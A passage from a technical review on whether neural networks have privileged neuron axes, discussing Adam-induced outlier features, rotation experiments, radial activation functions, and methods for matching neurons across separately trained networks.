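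With both changes, the results held up in larger models. At 1.4 billion parameters, kurtosis at later tokens fell from 351.9 to 3.0, and perplexity from 13.4 to 13.3.

These experiments also suggest that the outlier dimensions are not meaningful coordinates. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates took extreme values whatever text they gave the model, and they suspect that these coordinates represent no feature of the input. If they are right, Adam can break the rotational symmetry of the residual stream without aligning any recognisable feature with an axis.

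### Muon, SOAP and larger models

Muon is rotation-equivariant, so it should in principle remove the optimizer's contribution to outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 1.4 billion parameters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They wanted to remove outliers because quantisation fits all the activations into a few evenly spaced levels, and one extreme value leaves little precision for the rest.

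After 100 billion tokens, the model they had trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of 1,819. When they used Muon for every weight matrix, including the embeddings, it was still 361. They then returned the embeddings to Adam, which is cheaper, and made two other changes:

- They gave each normalisation layer a single gain, like the one Elhage and colleagues had used.
- They added a learned matrix between the embeddings and the residual stream, and another before the output layer. Each starts as an orthogonal matrix and can spread any outliers in the embeddings over many coordinates.

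With both changes, excess kurtosis fell to 0.04. It ranged from 67 to 1,575 in the models that combined Muon with Adam-trained embeddings but lacked one or both changes. Performance at full precision hardly changed. Adam averaged 41.5 on ten benchmarks with a perplexity of 11.4, and the full method averaged 41.4 with a perplexity of 11.2.

The added matrices resemble the independent rotations of Elhage and colleagues. Adam still works along the axes of the embedding matrix, but those axes no longer have to match the stream's axes. One of the other Muon runs had almost as high a kurtosis as the model trained with Adam, which shows how much the remaining sources of axis dependence can matter.

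Park and colleagues continued training with the full method for a trillion tokens, and the model remained free of outliers. It still concentrated attention on a few tokens, and none of their changes affected the softmax. So the ordinary softmax doesn't make outliers inevitable, although it seemed to contribute to them in the experiments with OrthoAdam.

Two natural alternatives would be Shampoo, another rotation-equivariant optimizer, and SOAP, which runs Adam along axes derived from Shampoo. Park and colleagues compared only their speed and memory use. Shampoo ran at about three-quarters of Adam's speed and needed roughly three times as much memory, while Muon ran at 98 per cent of Adam's speed.

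*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) reports that SOAP significantly reduced outliers. The researchers also reduced them while keeping Adam. They removed the normalisation layers, scaled down what each block adds to the stream, and controlled the attention scores separately to keep training stable. In models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, this version performed as well as the standard one. At the largest size, its kurtosis peaked at around 20 and was up to four orders of magnitude lower than the standard model's at the same point in training.

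This is surprising at first, because removing the learned gains alone did not help. In a smaller model, normalisation without learned weights produced the highest kurtosis of all the versions He and colleagues tried. Without gains or mean subtraction, normalisation treats every direction alike, so it can't determine which axes have outliers, but it can still affect how large the activations along those axes become. They link this growth to how similar the network's activation vectors become for different inputs. Adam may therefore determine where outliers appear, while other parts of the network determine how large they grow.

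The kurtosis values from He and colleagues aren't comparable with those of the other studies. They calculate the root-mean-square of each coordinate over many inputs, then apply a kurtosis formula to these averages without subtracting the mean. The minimum is 1, when all coordinates are equally large on average. This measure detects only coordinates that are persistently large. If each input had an outlier in a different coordinate, the averages would be equal and the measure would stay near 1, although the usual kurtosis of each vector would be high.

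*S2D* (2026), a paper on quantisation, draws on earlier work of this kind to describe extreme activations as preventable artefacts of AdamW. Several groups have removed these outliers with little or no loss of performance, which is good evidence that they are preventable, but the experiments don't support attributing them to AdamW alone.

### Why some rotations make Adam worse

Elhage and colleagues could rotate the residual stream without affecting the loss, but *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) found that rotating the parameter space can slow Adam considerably.

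Maes and colleagues left the network unchanged and rotated the space of its weights. Like Kaul and colleagues, they rotated each gradient, let Adam calculate its step, and rotated the step back. They varied how widely the rotation mixed the weights:

- A global rotation mixed weights from the entire network.
- A layer-wise rotation mixed weights only within each layer, and treated queries, keys and values as separate layers.
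- An input-wise rotation mixed only weights that leave the same neuron.
- An output-wise rotation mixed only weights that enter the same neuron.

Here "neuron" means any input or output coordinate of a weight matrix, including coordinates of the residual stream.

Global rotations slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16 per cent and that of a small vision transformer by 96 per cent, but barely affected ResNet-50, a convolutional image network. Output-wise rotations did no significant harm to any of the three and slightly helped GPT-2. In the two transformers, layer-wise rotations did more harm than input-wise rotations, and global rotations did the most.

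Maes and colleagues attribute the slowdown to changes in Adam's running averages of squared gradients. After a global rotation, each coordinate's gradient is a mixture of the gradients of many weights, so the averages become more alike. Adam's step sizes then vary less between coordinates, and Adam loses some of its advantage over SGD.

The independent-rotations model of Elhage and colleagues mixed weights much less. In a matrix that reads from the stream, it mixed only the weights entering one neuron, which corresponds to the output-wise rotations that Maes and colleagues found harmless. In a matrix that writes to the stream, it mixed only the weights leaving one hidden neuron, which is an input-wise rotation. Input-wise rotations slowed training when Maes and colleagues applied them throughout the network, but that included the matrices that read from the stream, where they mix weights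 belonging to different hidden neurons. Elhage and colleagues never mixed weights across hidden neurons, which may be why their loss stayed the same.

| Experiment | What the researchers rotated | Which weights the rotation mixed for Adam | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues, shared rotation | activations at every read and write | none | no measurable change |
| Elhage and colleagues, independent rotations | activations at every read and write | those linking one neuron to the stream | no measurable change |
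| Kaul and colleagues | gradients | those within one parameter | perplexity the same or slightly higher |
| Maes and colleagues, output-wise | gradients | those entering one neuron | no significant harm |
| Maes and colleagues, global | gradients | those of the entire network | 16 to 96 per cent slower in transformers |

OrthoAdam is a closer comparison, since it rotates gradients within each parameter, much like a layer-wise rotation. With the same softmax, OrthoAdam's perplexity was 0.1 to 0.5 higher than Adam's in five of six cases and equal in the sixth. Each difference is small enough to be noise, but their direction is consistent with a modest slowdown. Kaul and colleagues describe their method as having no performance penalty, and their full method, which includes the modified softmax, did match the standard models.

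Adam's advantage along the original axes is faster training, and Maes and colleagues did not examine what any neuron represents. They also got GPT-2 to train faster than it did along the original axes by running Adam along directions from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, which they recalculated every 200 steps.

They found that mixing the weights that enter one neuron was harmless, while mixing weights more broadly did damage. This suggests that Adam benefits more from distinguishing between neurons than between the individual weights of one neuron. It fits with Lau and Su's finding that rescaling each neuron's weights together can improve training.

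### Replacing the activation function

To learn whether elementwise activation functions create structure along the axes of a hidden layer, researchers can replace them with radial ones, which change only a vector's length. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, did this with two versions of tanh. The ordinary version applies tanh to each coordinate, and the radial version is

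$$\sigma(z) = \tanh(\lVert z\rVert)\,\frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}.$$

Ordinary and radial tanh agree exactly for any vector that lies along an axis. For example, both send $(1,0)$ to $(0.76,\,0)$. They differ in other directions. Ordinary tanh sends $(1,1)$ to $(0.76,\,0.76)$, which has length 1.08, while radial tanh sends it to $(0.63,\,0.63)$, which has length 0.89. Ordinary tanh keeps activations inside a cube, whose corners a network can use, while radial tanh keeps them inside a ball, which looks the same from every direction.

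Bird trained autoencoders in which only the activation function could single out an axis. He avoided classifiers because their output layers give each class its own coordinate, which could influence the earlier layers. He plotted the hidden activations by projecting them onto planes defined by the special axes. These plots also preserved the activations' lengths, while his earlier method measured only how many activations pointed in each direction.

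With ordinary tanh, the activations tended to form separate clusters arranged according to the function's symmetry, while with radial tanh they remained spread out more continuously. Bird found the same contrast with versions of leaky ReLU, which has a quite different shape, so the effect probably isn't specific to tanh.

This adds an important control to his earlier experiments, in which he moved the special directions and the activations moved with them. Every activation function he tried then had special directions of some kind, but the new comparison removes them altogether. It is also stronger evidence about neurons than any of the results on outlier dimensions, because it compares hidden layers with and without an elementwise function.

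Clusters can respect the symmetry of the axes without lying on them, so this doesn't show that each neuron represents one feature. The clusters could sit midway between several axes, for example, and each would then activate a combination of neurons. Bird suggests that his mechanism could help explain superposition as well as neurons that respond to a single concept. A radial network can also form clusters, for example by using its biases, when clusters suit the data or the task. The radial function removes only the tendency to arrange them around particular axes.

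Preliminary results linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error, so the structure that makes neurons easier to study might also reduce performance somewhat. But these results came from small autoencoders, and it is unclear whether a large language model with radial activations would behave the same way.

### Hidden neurons in a model without outliers

He et al., Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. all measured the residual stream, although He et al. call its outlier features "neurons". Maes et al. measured training speed. Even if an optimizer removes every outlier from the residual stream, the MLP's activation function can still make the axes of the hidden layer special.

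One of Park and colleagues' quantisation results suggests that the activation function still singles out the neuron axes. In some tests, they applied a Hadamard transform, a fixed rotation that spreads each value evenly over many coordinates, to the MLP's hidden activations before quantising them. At full precision, the outlier-free model's perplexity was 11.2 with or without the rotation. When they reduced the weights and activations to 4 bits, perplexity was 19.6 without the rotation and 13.5 with it. The hidden activations were evidently harder to round along their original axes, even though the residual stream had almost no excess kurtosis. This doesn't show that the neurons represent anything recognisable, because Gaussian noise passed through a ReLU would also be uneven along those axes.

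## Comparing neurons across training runs

The tests so far examined a single network or compared networks trained in different ways. To find out whether separate runs produce the same neurons, researchers first match neurons between networks by comparing their responses to the same inputs. They then need to determine how good a match to expect from networks that share no axes, which is harder.

### From activations to a matching score

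Suppose we show the same $M$ inputs to two networks and record one layer of each. This gives an $M \times N_x$ matrix $X$ and an $M \times N_y$ matrix $Y$, where each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. In a convolutional layer, a neuron produces a map of activations for each image. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) treats each position in the map as an additional sample and draws a random subset of these positions.

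Comparing neurons with the same number across training runs doesn't work, because the numbering is arbitrary. *Measured or Real?* (2026) compares image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Features with the same number in two networks had an average correlation of 0.005, which rose to 0.902 after the best rotation of one network's features. The networks had learned nearly the same geometry, but a rotation can mix features freely, so the high correlation doesn't show that single neurons correspond.

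Researchers must also choose whether to record activations before or after the nonlinearity. If two neurons receive opposite inputs, $z$ and $-z$, their correlation is −1 before a ReLU. For Gaussian inputs, the correlation between their outputs is about −0.47, because each neuron outputs zero whenever the other is active. Some studies ignore the sign of the correlation, and they would count these two neurons as a perfect match if they recorded activations before the ReLU. Ignoring the sign is reasonable for tanh or gated neurons, whose signs are arbitrary, but not for ReLU neurons.

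The next step is to subtract each column's mean and divide the result by its length. The inner product $x_i^\top y_j$ is then the Pearson correlation between neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the other. This removes differences in scale, which can vary freely in a ReLU network. A few extreme inputs can still dominate the correlations, so *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* leaves out the first token of each sentence, and the last one if it is punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens had activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which inflated the results.

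If the layers have the same width $N$, we can pair the neurons one to one. The permutation correlation is the average correlation under the best pairing:

$$\text{perm-corr}(X,Y) = \max_{p}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^\top y_{p(i)},$$

where $p$ ranges over all the orderings of the $N$ neurons. Brown and colleagues write it as a sum of covariances, which gives the same pairing if every neuron has a variance of 1.

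The best pairing has to take all the neurons into account together. Suppose that the correlations between two neurons in one network (rows) and two in the other (columns) are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.8\\0.7&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Pairing the two most correlated neurons first leaves the other two with a correlation of 0.1, for an average of 0.5. The other pairing gives 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.75. A layer of 512 neurons has too many possible pairings to try them all (the number has 1,167 digits), but standard assignment algorithms find the best one quickly.

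Khosla and Williams extended the score to layers of different widths. Their soft-matching score lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners:

$$s(X,Y) = \max_{P}\;\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j.$$

The entries of $P$ can't be negative, each row sums to $1/N_x$, and each column sums to $1/N_y$, so every neuron counts equally within its own network. This is an optimal transport problem, like moving goods from warehouses to shops as cheaply as possible when every warehouse must be emptied and every shop's order filled. If the widths are equal, the best plan can match neurons one to one, and the score equals the permutation correlation.

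A simpler method, semi-matching, pairs each neuron in $X$ with its most similar neuron in $Y$, even if another neuron is already paired with it. This favours wide layers. In an example from Khosla and Williams, $X$ and $Y$ have three neurons each and nothing in common, while a third network $Z$ has copies of all six. Semi-matching scores both $X$ and $Y$ as identical to $Z$, but as completely different from each other. The soft-matching score between $X$ and $Z$ is 0.5. Each neuron in $X$ has a weight of $1/3$, but its copy in $Z$ can accept only $1/6$, so half the weight goes to unrelated neurons.

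Even a perfect matching method can give a low score to two networks that represent the same features. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) notes that superposition is one reason, because networks can arrange the same features differently among their neurons. For example, with four independent features of equal variance, one network could have the neurons $f_1+f_2$ and $f_3+f_4$, and the other $f_1+f_3$ and $f_2+f_4$. Every neuron in the first network then has a correlation of 0.5 with every neuron in the second, so every pairing scores 0.5. A low score is therefore evidence that the networks have different neurons, but not that they represent different features.

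### How well unrelated neurons match

Choosing the best partner from hundreds of candidates produces a positive score even from noise. For two independent neurons and $M$ independent inputs, the measured correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt M$. The largest of $N$ such values is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above zero. With 512 candidates and 1,000 inputs, the best match for a given neuron therefore has a correlation of about

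$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 512}{1000}}\approx0.11.$$

The formula slightly overestimates the maximum at this size, and a more exact value is 0.10. One-to-one matching lowers the average a little further because two neurons can't share a partner.

Using more inputs reduces these chance matches. With 10,000 inputs, the formula gives 0.035. Researchers can also choose the pairs on one set of inputs and measure their correlation on another, which removes the bias from picking pairs that correlated by chance. The two sets should be independent. When *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compares language models with brain recordings, it keeps all the sentences of a passage in the same set, because neighbouring sentences share content and the brain signal changes slowly.

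Neither remedy helps when a layer's activations have few effective dimensions. Suppose both layers respond to the same 50 underlying properties of the input, and each neuron is a random mixture of them. Two such neurons have a true correlation of about $1/\sqrt{50}\approx0.14$, positive or negative, however many inputs we use. The formula now gives a best match of $\sqrt{2\ln512/50}\approx0.50$, and a more exact calculation gives 0.42. These correlations are real, so they reappear on new inputs, even though the two networks have no preferred axes in common.

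The score therefore needs a baseline with the same dimensions. Several are available, and they answer different questions:

| Baseline | What it preserves | What a higher score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One network's inputs in shuffled order | each neuron's range of activations | the two layers respond to the same properties of the input |
| One network's activations after a random rotation | the layer's geometry and effective dimensions | the two sets of axes agree better than random axes would |
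| Two untrained networks | the architecture and the inputs | training made the neurons more alike |

A matching score is also easier to interpret alongside the highest score that any choice of axes could reach. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compares soft matching with the best rotation and the best linear map, scoring each by the average correlation between units. If the rotation scores much higher than soft matching, the networks share a geometry that matching individual neurons doesn't capture.

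### Rotating one network gradually

Khosla and Williams used the rotated baseline to choose between the arbitrary and convergent basis hypotheses. Randomly rotating one network should lower the score if the convergent hypothesis is true, but leave it unchanged if the arbitrary hypothesis is true.

Instead of comparing only the two extremes, they turned the axes gradually. They drew a random rotation $Q$ and calculated

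$$Q^\alpha = \exp(\alpha\log Q),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1,$$

using the matrix versions of the exponential and logarithm. At $\alpha=0$ this leaves the activations alone, and at $\alpha=1$ it applies the full rotation. In the plane, if $Q$ turns vectors by 90 degrees, $Q^{0.5}$ turns them by 45. They excluded reflections here, because no gradual turn leads from the original axes to their mirror image. For each $\alpha$ they then calculated $s(XQ^\alpha,Y)$, rotating one network and leaving the other unchanged.

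They began with pairs of ResNet20 networks, a small convolutional architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The score was significantly higher along the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both an early and a late layer. It also fell when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a different architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

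This is good evidence that the axes of these networks match better than chance. Low-dimensional activations can't explain the match, because rotation preserves the number of dimensions, and neither can a shared architecture or dataset in the experiments that varied them. But the match was far from complete, and Khosla and Williams describe the bases as similar but "obviously not identical". Two networks can also have matching neurons that nobody can describe. Khosla and Williams add that, as far as anyone can tell, most hidden neurons have no meaning that people can recognise.

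The later paper *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* applies the rotated baseline to language models. It compares Pythia-160M, a small model, with 11 other models and with a second copy trained from another seed. The researchers recorded the residual stream while the models read 627 sentences, then paired each coordinate with its most strongly correlated partner. Several coordinates could share a partner. On new sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 along the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap is small, but the original axes had the higher correlation in all 12 pairs of models. The two copies of Pythia-160M matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered their score about as much as it did for unrelated models. Sharing an architecture therefore made the models more alike overall, but didn't noticeably increase the original axes' advantage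 over rotated ones.

The researchers also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it matched far better than the original axes did, so they call the axes only partially canonical. Their models include Mamba, which doesn't use attention, so attention can't be necessary for the effect.

Brains are a more distant comparison. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They add that these axes let a system use fewer active neurons and less wiring. Their conference abstract doesn't give the sizes of these effects.

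*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports that the language models' match with the brain was weak but also depended on the axes. When the researchers rotated the models' activations, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of brain scans of people reading sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It fell for all 12 models in both sets. This agreement is not evidence that single neurons in the models and the brain do the same thing, because a voxel, the smallest unit of a brain scan, combines the activity of a great many neurons.

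Comparisons with brains show why the choice of score matters. Khosla and Williams compared four image classifiers with three high-level visual pathways in the brain. A linear map from the networks' activations predicted the brain data about equally well for every kind of network, and ranked the pathways similarly each time. Under the soft-matching score, convolutional networks fitted the ventral pathway, which is important for recognising objects, better than transformers did, and all the networks fitted it better than the other two pathways. A linear map can hide such differences because it can combine the activations of several neurons to predict each brain response.

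### Does training make neurons more alike?

Brown and colleagues used a different baseline. Their interest in neuron matching came from research on merging networks. Suppose that we take two trained networks with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and move in a straight line from one to the other:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_1 + \alpha\,\theta_2.$$

The error usually rises along the way, and the size of the rise is called the barrier. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other lowers the barrier. Earlier studies had found that, after reordering, the barrier on CIFAR-10 was less than 2 percentage points of error in very wide networks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier shrank as networks got wider but remained large.

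Brown and colleagues tested a natural explanation, that wide networks learn the same neurons in a different order. This must be true at infinite width, where the neurons cover the whole range of possibilities and each has a counterpart in the other network. To test it at practical widths, they trained pairs of ResNet20 networks at up to 32 times the usual width and measured the permutation correlation averaged over all layers. The barrier fell as the networks became wider, but the permutation correlation hardly changed and stayed well below 1.

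The chance calculation above suggests why width helps so little. The correlation of the best match between random neurons grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. In 50 dimensions, finding a match with a correlation of 0.9 for a given neuron would typically take more than $10^{18}$ random candidates. Trained neurons aren't random, but if training doesn't lead two networks to learn the same neurons, extra width alone won't make their neurons match closely.

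Something else must make wide networks easier to merge, and Brown and colleagues suspected it was a greater tolerance for noise. When they merged pairs of trained networks without reordering any neurons, the barrier still fell significantly as width increased. When they averaged a trained network with a random one that had weights of the same size, accuracy also dropped less in wider networks, although the random network had learned nothing. These results are convincing evidence that easy merging is a poor measure of whether two networks have the same neurons.

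Brown and colleagues then compared pairs of trained networks with pairs of untrained networks, which had random weights. At every width except the narrowest, the untrained pairs had a higher permutation correlation. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that training leads networks to the same neurons.

Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar five years earlier with another measure. They looked for a group of neurons in each network such that either group could approximately reproduce the other. Each neuron's activation vector had to lie within $\epsilon$ times its own length of some weighted sum of the other group's activation vectors. They began with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removed any that failed, until none did. The score was the share of neurons that remained.

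For ResNets and VGG networks trained from different seeds, this share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the middle of deep networks. It was often higher near the input and the output, which Wang and colleagues attribute to both networks receiving the same images and having to produce the same answers. Very few of the smallest groups that matched by themselves contained only a handful of neurons. Yet two untrained networks showed some similarity, which the researchers attribute to all the weights coming from the same random distribution.

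The two observations on untrained networks aren't equivalent. The largest matching group depends on the space the neurons span, so if a whole layer matched, mixing all its neurons would not change the score. Only the small groups provide evidence about single neurons. The criterion is also strict, because a pair of neurons with a correlation of 0.9 still leaves a distance of 0.44 times the neuron's length, ignoring differences in the mean. So a layer could have almost no matches by this measure and still match better than chance under the soft-matching score.

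Random initial weights explain why untrained neurons resemble one another, but not why trained neurons resemble one another less. Training may reduce the resemblance by increasing the number of effective dimensions. If that number rose from 50 to 200, the best match expected by chance among 512 neurons would fall from 0.50 to 0.25, according to the formula. Trained networks could then have a lower permutation correlation even if their axes had moved closer together. Brown and colleagues did not measure the number of dimensions or repeat their comparison with rotated activations, so their result can't rule this out.

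### Why both results can hold

Khosla and Williams found that the axes of separately trained networks agree better than random axes. Brown and colleagues found that training usually makes the neurons of two networks match less well. These results may sound contradictory, but they come from different comparisons. The first group rotated one network of a trained pair, while the second group compared trained pairs with untrained ones and rotated neither. The following table shows how both could be true. The scores are invented:

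| | Original axes | One network rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 0.45 | ? |
| Two trained networks | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The bottom row has the pattern Khosla and Williams observed, since 0.35 is higher than 0.20. The first column has the pattern Brown and colleagues observed at most widths, since 0.35 is lower than 0.45.

The missing score determines how much of the agreement comes from training. If it were 0.44, the original axes would have an advantage of only 0.01 before training and 0.15 afterwards, so training would have created nearly all of it. If it were 0.30, the advantage would be 0.15 in both cases, and training would have added nothing. What we want is therefore a difference between two differences:

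$$(s_{\text{trained, original}} - s_{\text{trained, rotated}}) - (s_{\text{untrained, original}} - s_{\text{untrained, rotated}}).$$

Neither group published the missing score for a ReLU network, and apparently nobody else has either. This matters because ReLU outputs are skewed along their own axes even before training. *Measured or Real?* points out that these outputs are never negative, whereas a rotated copy usually has some negative coordinates. Two untrained networks could therefore match better along their original axes merely because both use a ReLU.

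A tiny example shows that this can happen. Take two untrained networks whose input is a single number $t$, drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each has one hidden neuron with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of −1, in some random order. The neurons output $\text{ReLU}(t)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-t)$, so the best pairing gives a correlation of exactly 1. Now rotate the outputs of one network by 45 degrees. They become

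$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(t)-\text{ReLU}(-t)}{\sqrt2}=\frac{t}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\text{ReLU}(t)+\text{ReLU}(-t)}{\sqrt2}=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt2}.$$

The best pairing now has correlations of 0.86 and 0.52, an average of 0.69. The networks match clearly better along the original axes, although neither has learned anything. With only one input dimension, every neuron has an exact counterpart, so the effect is much larger here than it would be in a real layer, where its size would have to be measured.

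The closest published measurement concerns the residual stream. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* follows pairs of Pythia models through training, from random initial weights to step 143,000. The two models in each pair had the same size but different seeds, and the five sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the advantage had grown at every size and averaged 0.014. Most of the growth came after about 30,000 steps.

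In these models, then, training created most of the agreement between axes. But this result can't replace the missing ReLU experiment. Before training, little distinguishes the axes of the residual stream from other directions, so we would expect their advantage to start near zero. A hidden MLP layer could start with a larger advantage.

Different measures may also show matches at different points in training. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared image networks across layers and throughout training. Matching single units gave lower scores than allowing rotations, but still above chance. Nearly all the eventual similarity appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy stopped improving. They infer that much of it comes from the networks' shared images and architecture rather than from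 the final solution to the task. Deeper layers also diverged when the networks were given unfamiliar kinds of images, while early layers stayed similar, so the choice of test inputs can change the result.

This is compatible with the late growth in Pythia because the image study tracked the similarity itself, while the Pythia study tracked the advantage of the original axes over rotated ones. Two networks can learn a similar geometry early, and their axes can align later. The studies also differ in their data, architectures and kinds of layer, so comparing them doesn't establish whether this usually happens.

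### Running the missing control

A researcher could fill the gap by taking pairs of untrained and trained ReLU networks, recording the same layer on the same inputs, and calculating all four scores. Ideally, the researcher would pair neurons using one set of images, score the pairs on another, and average over several random rotations. The activations need normalising again after each rotation, because mixing correlated neurons changes their variances. Each layer should have its own result, because averaging over all the layers, as Brown and colleagues did, could hide a layer in which training had a strong effect.

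Recording the activations before the ReLU avoids most of the problem. In an untrained layer with independent Gaussian weights and no biases, the matrix $W$ has the same probability distribution as $OW$ for any rotation $O$. Rotating the layer's pre-activations therefore gives, statistically, another untrained layer, so the original axes have no advantage on average, whatever the earlier layers do. With other common initial distributions, this is only approximately true, but the approximation improves as each neuron adds up more inputs.

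If the original axes have an advantage before the ReLU in trained networks, training must have produced it. An advantage after the ReLU may have partly existed before training. Khosla and Williams don't specify whether they recorded their convolutional layers before or after the ReLU, so their results alone can't show how much of the agreement the networks learned.

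## Whether convergence across runs confirms the argument

If the neurons of separately trained networks match better along their original axes than along rotated ones, the activation function isn't necessarily what made those axes meaningful, because other causes can make the axes of two runs agree. It could also have made them meaningful even if the neurons don't match, since two networks can each have all their features exactly on neurons without having the same features.

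### Axes that runs inherit

Agreement between networks can come from shared weights, as an experiment by Brown and colleagues shows. They gave two networks the same frozen early blocks. Sharing two blocks significantly improved the match, both in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. They also connected the lower layers of one network directly to the upper layers of the other, without reordering the coordinates in between. Sharing frozen blocks lowered the error of these combinations too, so the numbering of the coordinates had also become more alike.

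One possible explanation for the convergence was the skip path in these networks. In ResNet-20, each block adds its output to a running sum, and a ReLU then acts on the sum. Brown and colleagues removed this ReLU, which made the path fully linear and left ReLUs only inside the blocks. Freezing early blocks had much the same effect in both versions. They concluded that the linear path does not cause the convergence. By the same reasoning, the convergence doesn't depend on a ReLU on that path either.

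Agreement of this kind does not require a nonlinearity. Suppose two networks without activation functions share frozen layers that output 512 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. Each network adds its own independent contribution, with a variance of 0.25, to every coordinate. The correlation between corresponding coordinates is then $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If we randomly rotate one network's activations, the best matches fall to roughly 0.1. The original axes match much better than the rotated control, but they are still arbitrary, because if we had rotated the frozen layers' output beforehand, both networks would have used the new axes and matched just as well.

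Similarly, if two language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have matching neurons, the most likely reason is that both started with the same ones.

The optimizer could also make two runs match better along the neuron axes. Adam commutes with signed permutations but not with other rotations, so in principle it could have this effect even in a linear network. In the Pythia language models, the original axes of the residual stream gained a small advantage over rotated ones during training, although no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the stream directly. Adam and the separate normalisation gains for each coordinate are both possible causes.

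### Fixed weights and the shape of the data

In an ordinary network, the order of the neurons is arbitrary, so separate runs can agree only after reordering. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, asked what would make runs assign the same feature to the same numbered neuron. They studied layers whose weight matrix has the form

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D\odot W.$$

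Each run trains $W$ from new random weights, but $F$ and $D$ are fixed parts of the architecture and are the same in every run. In some versions, $D$ is a mask of zeros and ones that excludes certain connections from training.

Their explanation depends on how large a neuron's trained weights have to be. They define the realisation cost of a function for a given neuron as the smallest weight norm with which that neuron can compute the function on the data. Weight decay favours small weights, and gradient descent often does too. If a feature needs only small weights on neuron 3 but large weights on neuron 8, separate runs should therefore tend to put it on neuron 3.

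When the fixed weights $F$ are large compared with the trained ones, the cost of swapping two neurons depends mainly on how far apart their fixed weights are. Only differences along directions in which the data vary count. If the data have $k$ such directions, the layer has $m$ neurons, and the fixed weights have a typical size of $\sigma_F$, the smallest gap between two neurons is, with high probability, at least of the order of

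$$\sigma_F\,\sqrt k\;m^{-2/k}.$$

For 64 neurons, increasing $k$ from 2 to 32 raises this expression about 200-fold. With few directions, the neurons are crowded together and some are almost interchangeable.

Bürgin and colleagues tested this with artificial data by averaging the weights of separately trained networks without reordering their neurons. Training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data had 2 dimensions, 15.7 points with 8, and 6.1 points with 32. They used only two pairs of networks for each setting, but the trend is large and in the predicted direction.

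Masks alone usually had little effect. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, masks without fixed weights removed the permutation symmetry in theory, but the neurons still had to be reordered before averaging worked well. When the fixed weights were large enough, the neurons matched almost as well in their original order as in the best reordering.

Whether a mask was enough depended on the data. In another experiment, the input consisted of two numbers, and the researchers copied each one to between one and ten coordinates. Separate runs could be averaged successfully when each number appeared once, but not when it appeared ten times. A neuron that has lost its connection to one copy can use another, so the mask makes little difference to what each neuron can easily compute.

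The activation function acted on each coordinate separately in all these networks, yet the agreement between runs ranged from poor to nearly complete. Fixed weights and input statistics can therefore control convergence while the activation function stays the same. Ordinary networks have no matrix like $F$, so we can't infer from this result how much these causes contribute there. The theory also depends on separate runs learning much the same features, and the low matching scores of many ordinary networks give us reason to doubt that they do.

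Strong agreement can also come with less learning. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with dominant fixed weights stays close to its random starting features and can't approximate some functions well. Neurons that reappear reliably may therefore be the ones that training has changed least.

### Why disagreement does not refute a privileged basis

Suppose that 5,120 independent features are equally useful for a task, and that two networks each have a layer with room for 512 of them. Each network puts one feature on each neuron, so both layers are perfectly axis-aligned. If each network learns a random selection of features, the two will share about 51 on average, so only a tenth of the neurons will have an exact counterpart in the other network. The permutation correlation will be about 0.1, apart from chance matches.

 

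Superposition can also lower the score, because two networks may mix the same features differently. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* tests this on small networks that compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons and then reconstruct them. The researchers trained two networks of each size from different seeds and compared how their neurons weighted the features both networks represented. Almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5.

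They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the mixed features. Comparing these features instead of the neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, to nearly 1 with 32. With 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. The larger networks had therefore learned many of the same features but distributed them differently among their neurons, even though a ReLU privileged the neuron axes in both.

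### How a nonlinearity could force axes to match

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the strongest case for a link between nonlinearity and convergence. It proves that, under certain conditions, two networks with the same geometry in neighbouring layers must also have the same axes.

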